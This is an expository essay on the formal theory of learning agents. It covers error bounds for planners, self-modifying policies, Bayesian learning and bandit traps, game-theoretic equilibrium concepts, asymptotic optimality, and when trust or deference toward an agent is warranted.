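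Older formulas are looser. The simulation lemma, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh, limits the error in one policy's value to 2γe/(1 − γ)² when every one-step error is at most e. With the numbers above, this limit is 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that a bound proportional to the one-step error is the best of its kind when errors are tiny, but overstates the value error when they are large or the horizon is long. A sharper formula corrects this overstatement but doesn't change the loss in the two-action example.

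Errors can harm the agent even when they are random rather than chosen to harm it. Tětek and colleagues consider a case where each probability is too high or too low by e at random, independently of the others. In the environment they construct for this case, the expected loss is at least 11 out of 100 for γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01. A planner searches for the policy that looks best, so it is more likely to choose one that the errors favour.

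### Good at the start, worse later

In the last result, Tětek and colleagues study an agent that chooses both an action and its next policy at each step. Changing its policy has no direct effect on its rewards or on the world. The agent is ε-optimal at the start. They ask how much less it can earn from a later time on than it would if it went back to its original policy at that time.

A loss of d at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ · d at the start. Being ε-optimal at the start therefore allows an average loss at step t of up to

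ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

until this reaches the largest loss possible. On the rescaled measure with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.03 after 100 steps, 0.2 after 300 and 1 after 459. With γ = 0.9, it reaches 1 after only 44 steps.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 and a bad one gives 0. The agent has a numbered series of policies, each of which installs the next. The first 459 take the good action, and all later ones take the bad action. At the start, this plan is only 0.0099 short of optimal, because discounting gives rewards after step 459 almost no weight. From step 460 onwards, the agent receives no reward. If it reinstalled its first policy at that point, it would receive 1 per step for another 459 steps.

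A single policy that counted steps could behave the same way without self-modification. But self-modification can also defeat a stricter safeguard, in which designers verify that an agent's first policy would choose well after any history. The agent may have replaced that policy by the time a given history occurs.

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfect optimiser loses nothing by being able to modify itself, and Tětek and colleagues recover this result by setting ε to 0. The case ε = 0 also covers an agent that optimises perfectly with a slightly wrong belief. Such an agent can lose as much as the belief-error formula allows, but this limit does not grow with time, because the agent never installs a policy it believes is worse. An agent that optimises imperfectly can install such a policy, so the same limit is not guaranteed.

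These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimiser will decline this far. They also assume that nobody can step in to correct the agent. If the discount factor reflects what people want, the later collapse hardly matters, because they place almost no value on the far future. But designers often discount only because it makes planning easier. Those designers need a guarantee that also holds after later histories and covers every policy the agent might install.

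## Whether experience brings behaviour close to optimal

The agent that stayed in its room with a dogmatic prior would have been wrong forever, but few people would choose such a prior. An agent with a more reasonable one might correct its mistakes as it gathers evidence. Evidence makes an agent's predictions accurate for the course of action it follows, but whether its behaviour becomes nearly optimal depends on whether it keeps trying the alternatives and can recover from its mistakes.

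### What Bayesian learning delivers

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the actual environment μ a positive weight w, however small. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, with such a prior, the agent's mixture ξ and the actual environment come to give nearly the same probability to every future event as the history grows. This merging of opinions happens with probability 1 along the histories that the agent's own policy produces. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the environment can change over time, so it may contain other learning agents.

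The result rests on a simple inequality. Since ξ includes μ with weight w, every history h satisfies

ξ(h) ≥ w · μ(h).

When the mixture predicts worse than μ, the ratio of ξ(h) to μ(h) tends to fall. This ratio can never fall below w, so the mixture cannot keep predicting badly forever.

A related bound limits the total prediction error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. The expected error summed over all steps is at most ln(1/w). For a world whose shortest description has 100 bits, w is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the limit is 69.3. A prediction that is off by more than 0.1 in the probability of some event adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the agent makes at most about 3,500 such predictions on average, however long it lives. Even a tiny prior weight is therefore enough for accurate prediction in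 the long run, although it gave no useful limit on the agent's loss.

This is why an agent learns the value of its own policy but not what it would get from actions it has stopped taking.

### Giving up on the better arm

In a 1974 paper on how shops set prices, Michael Rothschild showed that a perfectly rational learner can settle permanently on the wrong option. A bandit problem with two arms illustrates why. Arm A gives a known reward of 0.6 at every step. Arm B is either good, giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, or bad, always giving 0. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to each possibility, discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9, and plans perfectly.

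Let p be the agent's probability that B is good. A single success proves that B is good, and the agent then stays with it. Trying B once and returning to A after a failure is therefore worth

0.1 · 0.8p + 0.9 · [0.8p · 0.8 + (1 − 0.8p) · 0.6] = 0.54 + 0.224p.

This exceeds the 0.6 from A only if p is above 0.268. A longer experiment would not change the threshold, since each failure lowers p further.

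The agent starts at p = 0.5, so it tries B. If B is good, the trial still fails with probability 0.2. After a failure, p drops to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, and the agent switches to A. From then on it receives 0.6 at every step, exactly as it predicts, and learns nothing more about B. Its belief stays at about 0.17 forever, and it loses 0.2 per step compared with pulling B.

A more patient agent gives up less easily, but it still gives up:

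| Discount factor | Belief below which the agent gives up | Failures needed | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.268 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 3 | 0.008 |
| 0.999 | 0.0037 | 4 | 0.0016 |

This agent had a sensible prior that gave the truth a probability of one half. Given what it knew, it was right to stop experimenting, because the expected loss from more experiments exceeded the expected benefit. Bayesian learning made its predictions accurate but did not make its behaviour optimal.

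### Three equilibrium concepts

Game theorists face the same problem when several agents learn about one another. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is the best response to the policies that the others actually follow. Learners may settle for less, because they judge their policies by beliefs that experience has tested only in part. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced subjective equilibrium in 1993, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium in the same year. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo added Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016. In all three, each player does what is best according to its beliefs, but the beliefs have to meet different standards:

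| Concept | What beliefs must get right | What they may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective equilibrium | the probability of everything the player observes under its own policy | the results of actions it never takes, including their rewards |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | what the other players do wherever play actually goes | what they would do elsewhere |
| Berk–Nash equilibrium | nothing exactly, but they must fit the data as well as the player's models allow | anything, including how often observed events occur |

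**Subjective equilibrium.** The bandit player that has settled on A is in a subjective equilibrium with its environment because it chooses the best action given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. In general environments, being in a subjective equilibrium places almost no limit on how badly agents can do. Meulemans and colleagues showed that any deterministic policy can be optimal under a belief that observation never contradicts, so any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective equilibrium.

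Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem applies to a narrower setting. The players repeat the same game indefinitely, see one another's moves and know their own payoffs. Each starts with independent beliefs about the others' policies and plays a best response to those beliefs. The beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Under these conditions, the players' behaviour eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching policy.

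Merging leads the players to an approximate subjective equilibrium. This equilibrium looks like a Nash equilibrium even though players may be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. Because everyone can see who deviated, we can rewrite the other players' policies to respond to each deviation as the deviating player expected. This doesn't change what happens, but it makes each policy a best response.

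This does not mean that each player does nearly as well as it could against its actual opponents. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players use a "waiting" strategy, which defects until the other player cooperates and then cooperates for as long as the other does. Each player assigns probability 0.99 to the other always defecting and 0.01 to the other using the waiting strategy.

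With γ = 0.9, defecting forever is worth 0.25. A player can find out whether the other is waiting only by cooperating for two rounds, because the reply comes in the second. This test is worth 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025 against a player that always defects and 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 against one that is waiting. The average under the player's beliefs is 0.207, which is less than 0.25, so it never runs the test. Its beliefs never change either, because both hypotheses predict the defection it sees. Play looks exactly like the Nash equilibrium in which both players always defect, but each player could have had 0.675 instead of 0.25. A player would run the test only if it gave waiting a probability above about 0.1.

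Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They say the theorem guarantees that every policy eventually becomes an ε-best response, one within ε of the best reply to the others' actual policies. The waiting players show that this wording is too strong. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later claimed only that play resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium.

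In Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibrium, players know the game's rules and payoffs and are uncertain only about what the others would do. The waiting players meet this definition too, so knowing the rules does not prevent large losses.

With three players, the outcome may not match that of any Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann and then Bob can each continue or quit. If both continue, each gets 0.3. If either quits, Carol chooses left or right without knowing who quit. Left gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, and right gives Ann 0 and Bob 1. Ann expects Carol to go right and Bob expects her to go left, so both continue and Carol never moves. If Carol would go left with probability c, Ann would get c on average by quitting, and Bob would get 1 − c. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so Ann or Bob could gain at least 0.2 by quitting. In a Nash equilibrium, both would be right about Carol, and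 one of them would quit. The rewriting argument fails here because Carol doesn't know who quit, so she cannot go right after Ann quits and left after Bob quits, as they expect.

**Berk–Nash equilibrium.** Esponda and Pouzo do not assume a grain of truth. Their players consider only a limited set of models, which may all be false. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian learner in this position comes to favour the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, players act on the models that best fit the data their own behaviour produces.

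Suppose that arm A actually pays 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.9, but the agent considers only two models:

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Whichever arm the agent pulls, Model 1 fits the data better. Each pull of A multiplies the odds in favour of Model 1 by about 1.22 on average, and each pull of B by about 1.53. The agent therefore becomes certain of Model 1 and pulls A, losing 0.4 per step. Forcing it to try B would only make it more confident in Model 1. In the earlier bandit problem, the agent would have learned the truth from more trials of B, but here none of its hypotheses is true. An agent with a single false model learns nothing and can lose almost all the available reward.

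### How agents can model one another

A grain of truth is hard to achieve when the environment contains other learners. Suppose you and I each consider a set of policies that the other might follow. My best response may not be in your set. If you add it, your beliefs change, and your best response may change to a policy that is not in my set.

Some small sets of policies contain a player's best response whatever weights the player gives the policies in the set. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such set consists of the policies that cooperate until a fixed time or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

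Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved the general problem in 2016 with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced a year earlier for games with a single round. Wyeth's agent also relies on such an oracle. It answers questions of the form "Does this program, given this input, output 1 with a probability above p?" The program may itself consult the oracle, so it could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. Here it gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.5.

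An agent's belief can be a mixture of all the policies that a program can compute with the oracle's help. The agent can use the oracle to find and follow a best response to that belief, so the best response is in the same set, which removes the circularity. Wyeth and colleagues use this construction to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for a set that includes every computable policy, and to give Self-AIXI a set of candidate policies that includes its own.

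Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar's theorem requires, roughly, that for every randomised policy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomised policy could take. The oracle's random answers allow policies that violate this condition. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails when the payoffs are changed by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. Their result does not apply to the set used by Wyeth and colleagues, because it contains only countably many games and policies.

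Their solution works even in matching pennies, where two players each pick heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random. Two Bayesian players who know the game and care mostly about the current round learn to play approximately this way, even though a Bayesian never needs to randomise. They come to value heads and tails equally, and the oracle breaks the tie.

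A reflective oracle is not computable, but an algorithm can approximate one. Each of the algorithm's answers eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell when it has. Wyeth and colleagues are more concerned that all players have to share the same oracle, which they find hard to justify for people. This assumption is more natural for an agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

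The grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn the rules. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that two Bayesian players with dogmatic priors may never reach equilibrium in matching pennies. For example, one player might repeat "heads, heads, tails" while the other always picks heads, because each expects disaster if it changes. The player who wants the picks to match wins two rounds in three, and the other wins one in three. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

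### Equilibria among agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues extend these results to agents with a joint belief about themselves and the world. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its joint belief, and its observations do not contradict that belief. They prove that in repeated games, agents with a grain of truth come to play approximately such an equilibrium if their beliefs give every action a positive probability.

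Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that do not know they are identical. Each agent gives a prior probability α to "the other player is my copy" and 1 − α to "the other player's policy is an independent draw from my prior". They care only about the current round. After k rounds in which both defected, the odds of a copy against an independent player are

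α : (1 − α) · m,

where m is the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would have defected in all k rounds. A copy is certain to have matched the agent's moves, while an independent player had only probability m of doing so. With the payoffs in the earlier example of two copies (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), cooperation is better once a copy is more likely than not.

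Let α = 0.1, and suppose that 5% of policies never cooperate and that, in each round, half of the other policies still defecting start to cooperate. After three rounds, m is about 0.17 and the odds of a copy are 0.66 to 1, so both agents defect again. After four rounds, m is about 0.11 and the odds are just above 1, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If 20% of policies never cooperated, the odds would never rise above 0.56, and the agents would defect forever. The agents' priors determine which outcome they reach, and their experience then confirms it. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, but the payoff per round is twice as high when the agents cooperate.

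Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, which replaces private beliefs about deviations with a shared rule for how the agents' choices depend on one another. Agents that start with the same joint belief come to behave approximately as in such an equilibrium. Without a shared belief, some subjective embedded equilibria don't match any embedded equilibrium, even in repeated games. If the agents also have to learn about rewards, almost anything can again be a subjective equilibrium. They conclude that such agents need to explore, because rational learning with a grain of truth is not enough.

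### Asymptotic optimality

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them, its loss shrinks towards zero as time goes on. Researchers measure the loss from the current history onwards, as

V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h).

In the strong version, the loss goes to zero with probability 1. The "in mean" version requires only that the average loss over possible histories goes to zero, and the weak version requires that the average loss over time goes to zero.

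Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, even in the weak sense, when the class of environments is very broad. As in the bandit, AIXI eventually stops exploring because it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense. According to Kim and Lee's account of the result, no such policy can keep its eventual loss within ε in every environment if ε is below 1/4.

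A simplified argument shows why, though with a smaller threshold. Take an environment where "stay" gives a reward of 0.5 and "try" gives 0, with γ = 0.9. Trying three times in a row loses at least (1 − 0.9³) × 0.5 ≈ 0.136. A deterministic policy whose loss eventually stays below 0.13 must therefore stop trying three times in a row after some time T. Now suppose a second environment is identical, except that three tries in a row after time T unlock a reward of 1 forever. The policy behaves the same way in both environments, so it never finds this reward. It gets at most 0.5 in the second environment, when it could get 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. So for every deterministic policy, there is an environment where its loss does not eventually stay below 0.13.

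This argument need not apply to a random policy, because no environment can be built around the moment when the policy stops exploring. The policy can keep starting runs of three tries at unpredictable times, rarely enough that the average loss they cause goes to zero but often enough that it is certain to start another after any given T. Its loss still rises to about 0.136 during each run, so an agent of this kind achieves optimality in mean but not in the strong sense.

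Thompson sampling explores in this way. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the earlier bandit problem, an agent that has seen B fail once assigns a probability of 1/6 to B being good, so it has a one in six chance of pulling B again at its next draw. If B is good and the agent keeps to each draw for seven steps, the chance that all seven pulls fail is only about 0.00001. Even after seven failures, the agent still assigns some probability to B being good, so it will eventually try B again. It is therefore certain to discover a good arm, unlike the perfect planner.

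Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in very general environments. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein combined this result with reflective oracles to show that Thompson samplers in any computable game reach approximate equilibrium, meaning that for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player plays an ε-best response goes to 1. The players need not know the rules or even that other players exist. This is stronger than Kalai and Lehrer's result in one important respect, because each policy becomes nearly optimal against the policies the others actually follow. The players still do not learn to respond well in situations that never arise.

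### AIQI and the price of a strong guarantee

Kim and Lee's AIQI comes close to the strong version. At each step, it predicts the total reward it will collect over the next H steps after each possible action. It acts at random with probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction. The total that follows an action is known only H steps later, so AIQI uses N separate predictors in turn. Each learns from totals that are N steps apart, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M.

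If the predictors contain a grain of truth, AIQI's loss eventually stays within ε with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this guarantee requires M to be at least 1,000, H to be 66 and N to be at least 104, in addition to the limit of one random action in a thousand given earlier. If several AIQI agents meet these conditions, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The agent's predictions have to be accurate for every sequence of actions, so the exploration rate must stay fixed to give each sequence some probability of occurring. But that probability can be tiny. With two actions and the numbers above, the proof considers sequences of up to 39 actions, and AIQI has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁹ of taking a given 39-action sequence through random exploration alone. The guarantee therefore applies only once the error in the agent's predictions falls below about 10⁻¹²⁹. AIQI may do well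 much sooner, but the guarantee doesn't provide a useful estimate of when.

### Why traps weaken the guarantee

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best that it can still achieve. Once a swimmer has jumped in and drowned, every policy is worth 0, so the swimmer's loss is 0 and its behaviour counts as optimal from then on. The definition does not include the value lost by jumping.

Asymptotic optimality can even require an agent to enter a trap. In the earlier example, the agent's room gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and its door leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 forever. To be asymptotically optimal in both worlds, the agent must eventually open the door in the good one, since staying loses 0.9 per step. But the two worlds look the same until the door opens, so the agent is just as certain to open it in the bad one. It then gets 0 instead of 0.1 per step, yet still counts as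 asymptotically optimal because no policy can do better once the door is open. An agent that never opens the door gets more reward in the bad world but is not asymptotically optimal in the good one.

A fixed exploration rate creates a similar danger. Suppose AIQI has two actions, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that is always fatal, and that it has learned which is which. With an exploration rate of τ = 0.001, it takes the fatal action with probability 0.0005 at each step. Its chance of surviving is about 61% over 1,000 steps and below 1% over 10,000. With γ = 0.9, its loss is only about 0.005 while it is alive, because discounting gives little weight to distant deaths, and 0 after it dies. The agent therefore stays well within ε = 0.1 at every step, although it is almost certain to die.

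These guarantees are therefore much more informative in environments where an agent can recover from any mistake. Where some mistakes are permanent, someone relying on the agent also needs to know how much it could lose before it learns.

### Learning to act well without learning the truth

An agent does not always need to find out which environment it is in to behave optimally. Ronald Ortner's *Optimal Behavior is Easier to Learn than the Truth* (2016) considers a learner with a set of possible models, one of which is true. Some algorithms learn to behave optimally in this setting without trying to identify the true model, and Ortner shows that in some cases any attempt to identify it must fail.

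Suppose a swimmer can move to one of two islands but can never leave the one it chooses. It knows that the eastern island gives a reward of 1 per step. The western island gives either 0.4 or 0.8, and the swimmer doesn't know which. Going east is optimal in both cases, so the swimmer will never learn the western island's reward, which it could do only by giving up the better island.

An unresolved belief does no harm if the same action is best under every hypothesis that the evidence leaves open. But the bandit player that gave up on B never settled the hypothesis that determined which arm to pull.

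## When trust in an agent is warranted

Trusting an agent here means letting its choices affect something one cares about while knowing that they might turn out badly. Someone deciding whether to do this rarely knows the best value the agent could achieve, so they cannot calculate its loss. They may instead rely on the agent's confidence in itself, their own confidence in it, or evidence of how well it performs. An agent can perform poorly even when both it and its observers are completely confident. Evidence is a better ground for trust, but only if it also covers what would have happened had the agent chosen differently.

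### Trust and trustworthiness

A widely applicable definition of warranted trust comes from Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper they wrote with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg. On their account, a person trusts an AI system if they believe that it can keep a "contract" and they accept the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever the person expects of the system, such as correct answers or equal treatment of different groups. The system is trustworthy if it really can keep the contract, and trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness is what causes it. (They keep the word "reliance" for machines to which people attribute no intentions, but nothing here depends on that distinction.)

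This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse without changing its appearance, and measure that trust again. If people trusted the system because of its attractive interface, their trust will stay the same, so it was unwarranted even if the system was good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

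The contract has to be explicit because an agent can keep one contract while breaking another. AIXI always keeps the contract "follow a policy that is optimal by your own beliefs", but with a dogmatic prior it breaks the contract "earn nearly as much as possible in the actual environment". A contract can also cover only part of what an agent does. Jacovi and Miller describe a system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time. A person who can tell which kinds of question it gets right may still have good reason to trust it on those.

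### The agent's confidence in itself

We can apply the same experiment to an agent's trust in itself. The agent described earlier stays in its room because it gives a probability of 0.95 to the door leading to hell. Staying is a serious mistake if the door leads to heaven, but it is right if someone secretly replaces heaven with hell. The agent is equally confident in both cases, so its confidence is unwarranted even when staying is right.

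Philosophers have studied a related question, which is whether people should trust their own future beliefs. Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection principle in 1984. If P₀ gives someone's probabilities now and P₁ gives their probabilities later, it requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

for any statement A. Someone who obeys it treats their future self as an expert. *Superconditioning* (2024) reports wide agreement that the principle does not hold in general. The counterexamples mainly resemble the story of Ulysses, as van Fraassen (1995) put it in a reply to critics, because Ulysses knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment.

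Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects several such cases. In one, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% certain they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they will take it should not believe now that they can fly. In another, a person eating spaghetti knows they will later forget tonight's dinner and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. They should not lower their present probability that they are having spaghetti tonight to 0.1. Briggs therefore restricts Reflection to people who are certain they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence, and argues that people who are nearly certain of this should come close to obeying Reflection.

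How close they come depends on the form of the principle. Suppose you give a probability of 0.01 to someone slipping LSQ into your drink, which would make you 99% certain that you could fly. You would never believe this without the drug. Your average future probability of being able to fly is then 0.0099, close to your present probability of 0. But given that you will be 99% certain you can fly, your present probability is still 0, not 0.99, because you would be that certain only if you had taken the drug. The swimmer had the same difficulty with jumping.

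Obeying Reflection perfectly doesn't make an agent's beliefs accurate either. The agent in the room updates by Bayes' rule on true evidence and expects to continue doing so. It therefore obeys the principle, but it keeps its mistaken belief about the door forever.

The agent in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, which acts on the mathematical statements it can prove, faces a further obstacle. By Löb's theorem, if it proves "if I prove Y, then Y is true", it can also prove Y. If it could prove that conditional for every statement, it would therefore prove false statements too. The post leaves open whether an agent could consistently hold a weaker belief, that the statements it gives a probability of p will be true with a frequency within 0.01 of p. A positive answer would show that an agent can trust itself without contradiction, but not that its trust is warranted.

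### Deferring to someone else's judgment

An observer who judges the agent from outside can avoid some of these problems, but has to decide when to prefer the agent's opinions. Copying them exactly is not always right. In an example from Dorst's *Evidence* (2016), three engineers assess whether a plane is safe. Lois gives a probability of 0.5 that it is, and Hiedi gives 0.9. Mil settles on 0.7, partly out of respect for Hiedi's expertise. If Mil then learns that the evidence supported exactly 0.7, she also learns that Hiedi misjudged it, so she should lower her own probability to 0.6.

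Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose a more practical standard in *Deference Done Better*. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather have it made using the expert's probabilities than your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

One of their examples can be restated using a coin that has already landed. You give heads a probability of 0.5. The expert gives heads 0.9 if the coin landed heads and 0.2 if it landed tails. If you learn that the expert's probability is 0.9, you know the coin landed heads, so your probability should be 1. Under Reflection, you would wrongly adopt 0.9. You would still want the expert to bet for you, because the expert bets on the correct side either way. On an even bet that wins or loses 1, your expected winnings are 1 if the expert chooses the side and 0 if you do.

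Under a weaker version of Reflection, you should adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what the expert's own opinions are. This gives the right result in the coin case, but it also permits trust in bad advisers. Suppose another adviser assigns heads a probability of 0.2 if the coin landed heads and 0.8 if it landed tails. This adviser loses every even bet but still passes the weaker test, because anyone who learns the adviser's opinions can work out how the coin landed.

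Dorst and colleagues prove that the power-of-attorney condition is equivalent to one they call Total Trust:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and threshold t. In words, learning that the expert's estimate is high should make yours at least as high as the threshold. Dorst had earlier conjectured that a similar condition on the probabilities of statements would be enough, but the later paper gives a counterexample. The power-of-attorney condition is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own, by any reasonable measure of accuracy.

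An observer can satisfy this condition without treating the expert as perfect. *Local Trust* describes a slightly overconfident forecaster. When she announces a 75% chance, an observer should settle on 70%. Whatever the payoffs, the observer would still do better to let her decide than to decide without hearing her forecast.

All these conditions use the observer's own probabilities, so an observer can expect to do better by letting the expert decide and still be mistaken about the expert.

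### Endorsement and legitimacy

Abram Demski uses similar conditions to describe how one agent can recognise another as a good source of beliefs or choices. Let P₁ be Alice's probabilities and P₂ Bob's. Alice belief-endorses Bob about X if, for every probability p that Bob might have,

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p.

The quotation marks show that Alice has beliefs about Bob's belief. Suppose Bob glimpses a coin after it lands and assigns probability 0.9 to the side he thinks he saw. If Alice thinks such glimpses are right 90% of the time, then when she learns that Bob gives heads 0.9, she does too, so she endorses his belief. If she thinks they are right only 60% of the time, she gives heads 0.6, so she doesn't endorse his belief.

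Control endorsement concerns choices. Let A be a set of actions, and let C₁ and C₂ be the ways in which Alice and Bob choose from it, each with their own beliefs but both aiming at Bob's goal. Alice control-endorses Bob if, for every action a that he might choose,

C₁(A | "C₂(A) = a") = a.

Alice endorses Bob's choice if she would make the same choice in his place, knowing what he had chosen. Suppose Bob glimpses a coin and must bet on heads or tails, gaining 1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. If Alice thinks his glimpses are right only 60% of the time, she would still copy his bet. Now suppose a wrong bet loses 2 and Bob may also decline to bet. Bob thinks he is right with probability 0.9, so he expects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from betting and bets. Alice expects 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and would decline. Her opinion of his eyesight is the same in both cases, so whether she endorses his choices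 also depends on the options and the stakes.

Demski distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy. A way of reasoning is legitimate if it reliably tends towards the truth, as correct proofs and well-conducted science do. People can reject something legitimate at the time, as when a pupil resents the homework that later leads them to love mathematics. They can also endorse something illegitimate. Demski has no formal definition of legitimacy, and suspects that designers can only align an AI with particular forms of endorsement and hope that these come close to legitimacy. He also objects to designers overriding what people endorse with the designers' own guess at what is legitimate.

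Endorsement would be easier to use if observers could rank advisers by it. Demski suggested that Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she still follows Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but not the reverse. He expected this relation to be transitive, but a commenter found a counterexample. Alice has to match a hidden fair coin, and there are three advisers:

- Y looks at the coin and names the wrong side with probability 1/4.
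- Z looks at the coin and names the wrong side with probability 1/100.
- X does not report on the coin at all. X plays 1 if Z has failed and 0 otherwise.

If Alice hears X and Y, she follows Y, because X tells her nothing about the coin without Z's answer. If she hears Y and Z, she follows Z, because when they disagree, the odds that Z is right are 0.99 × 0.25 to 0.01 × 0.75, or 33 to 1. A transitive ranking would then place Z above X. But if she hears X and Z and X plays 1, she knows that Z is wrong and does the opposite of what Z advises. An observer who ranked the advisers in pairs and consulted only Z would miss this signal from X.

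### When the observer shares the agent's mistake

All of these conditions can hold while the agent performs very poorly. Suppose an observer has the same beliefs as the agent in the room and knows that their beliefs match. Both value staying at 0.1 and opening the door at 0.05, although the door in fact leads to heaven.

| Condition | How it applies to the observer |
|---|---|
| Belief endorsement | On learning that the agent gives hell 0.95, the observer gives it 0.95. |
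| Control endorsement | On learning that the agent stays, the observer would stay too. |
| Power of attorney | Letting the agent decide has an expected value of 0.1, the same as the observer's own best choice. |

The observer fully endorses the agent, yet the agent earns 0.1 when it could earn 1. Looking inside the agent wouldn't help this observer. Jacovi and Miller say people gain "intrinsic" trust when they understand how a system reasons and that reasoning matches their own idea of good reasoning. The agent correctly applies Bayes' rule to a prior the observer accepts, so its reasoning looks flawless to the observer.

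The agent also has a flawless record of predicting its reward, but that record is equally consistent with heaven and hell. A hundred more observers with the same prior would endorse the agent too, but their agreement would add no information about the door.

An observer with different beliefs may notice the problem. Opening the door looks better than staying to anyone who gives hell a probability below 0.9, so an observer who gives it 0.5 values opening at 0.5 and disagrees with the agent's choice to stay. But if the door did lead to hell, following this observer's advice would reduce the agent's reward from 0.1 to 0. The disagreement is a reason to test the belief about where the door leads, but it doesn't show who is right.

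### Trusting without predicting

An observer often needs to trust an agent whose actions they cannot foresee. Someone who hires a better chess player to finish a game cannot predict that player's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called for theories of trust to allow for this. Their Vingean principle requires that one agent be able to trust another by reasoning about its general properties, without knowing its actions in advance. Such trust relies on claim (b), that the policy is optimal, but not on claim (a), which specifies the policy.

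Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, apply the principle to an agent and its later self. By their definition, the earlier self trusts the later self if it would not prefer to modify the later self when given the opportunity. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is never motivated to remove it, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

Not every agent trusts its later self in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After seeing heads, an agent that considers only what it can still gain refuses to pay. Its earlier self would therefore want to modify it.

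Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict by judging each choice from the agent's prior. Its first version, UDT 1.0, has the agent respond to each observation with the action that has the highest expected utility under the prior. The agent chooses one response at a time, so it can still fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to pressing red the other time, the expected payoff is 5r dollars for red and 10(1 − r) for green, so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. Like the swimmer, it rejects the better plan because it expects not to carry it out.

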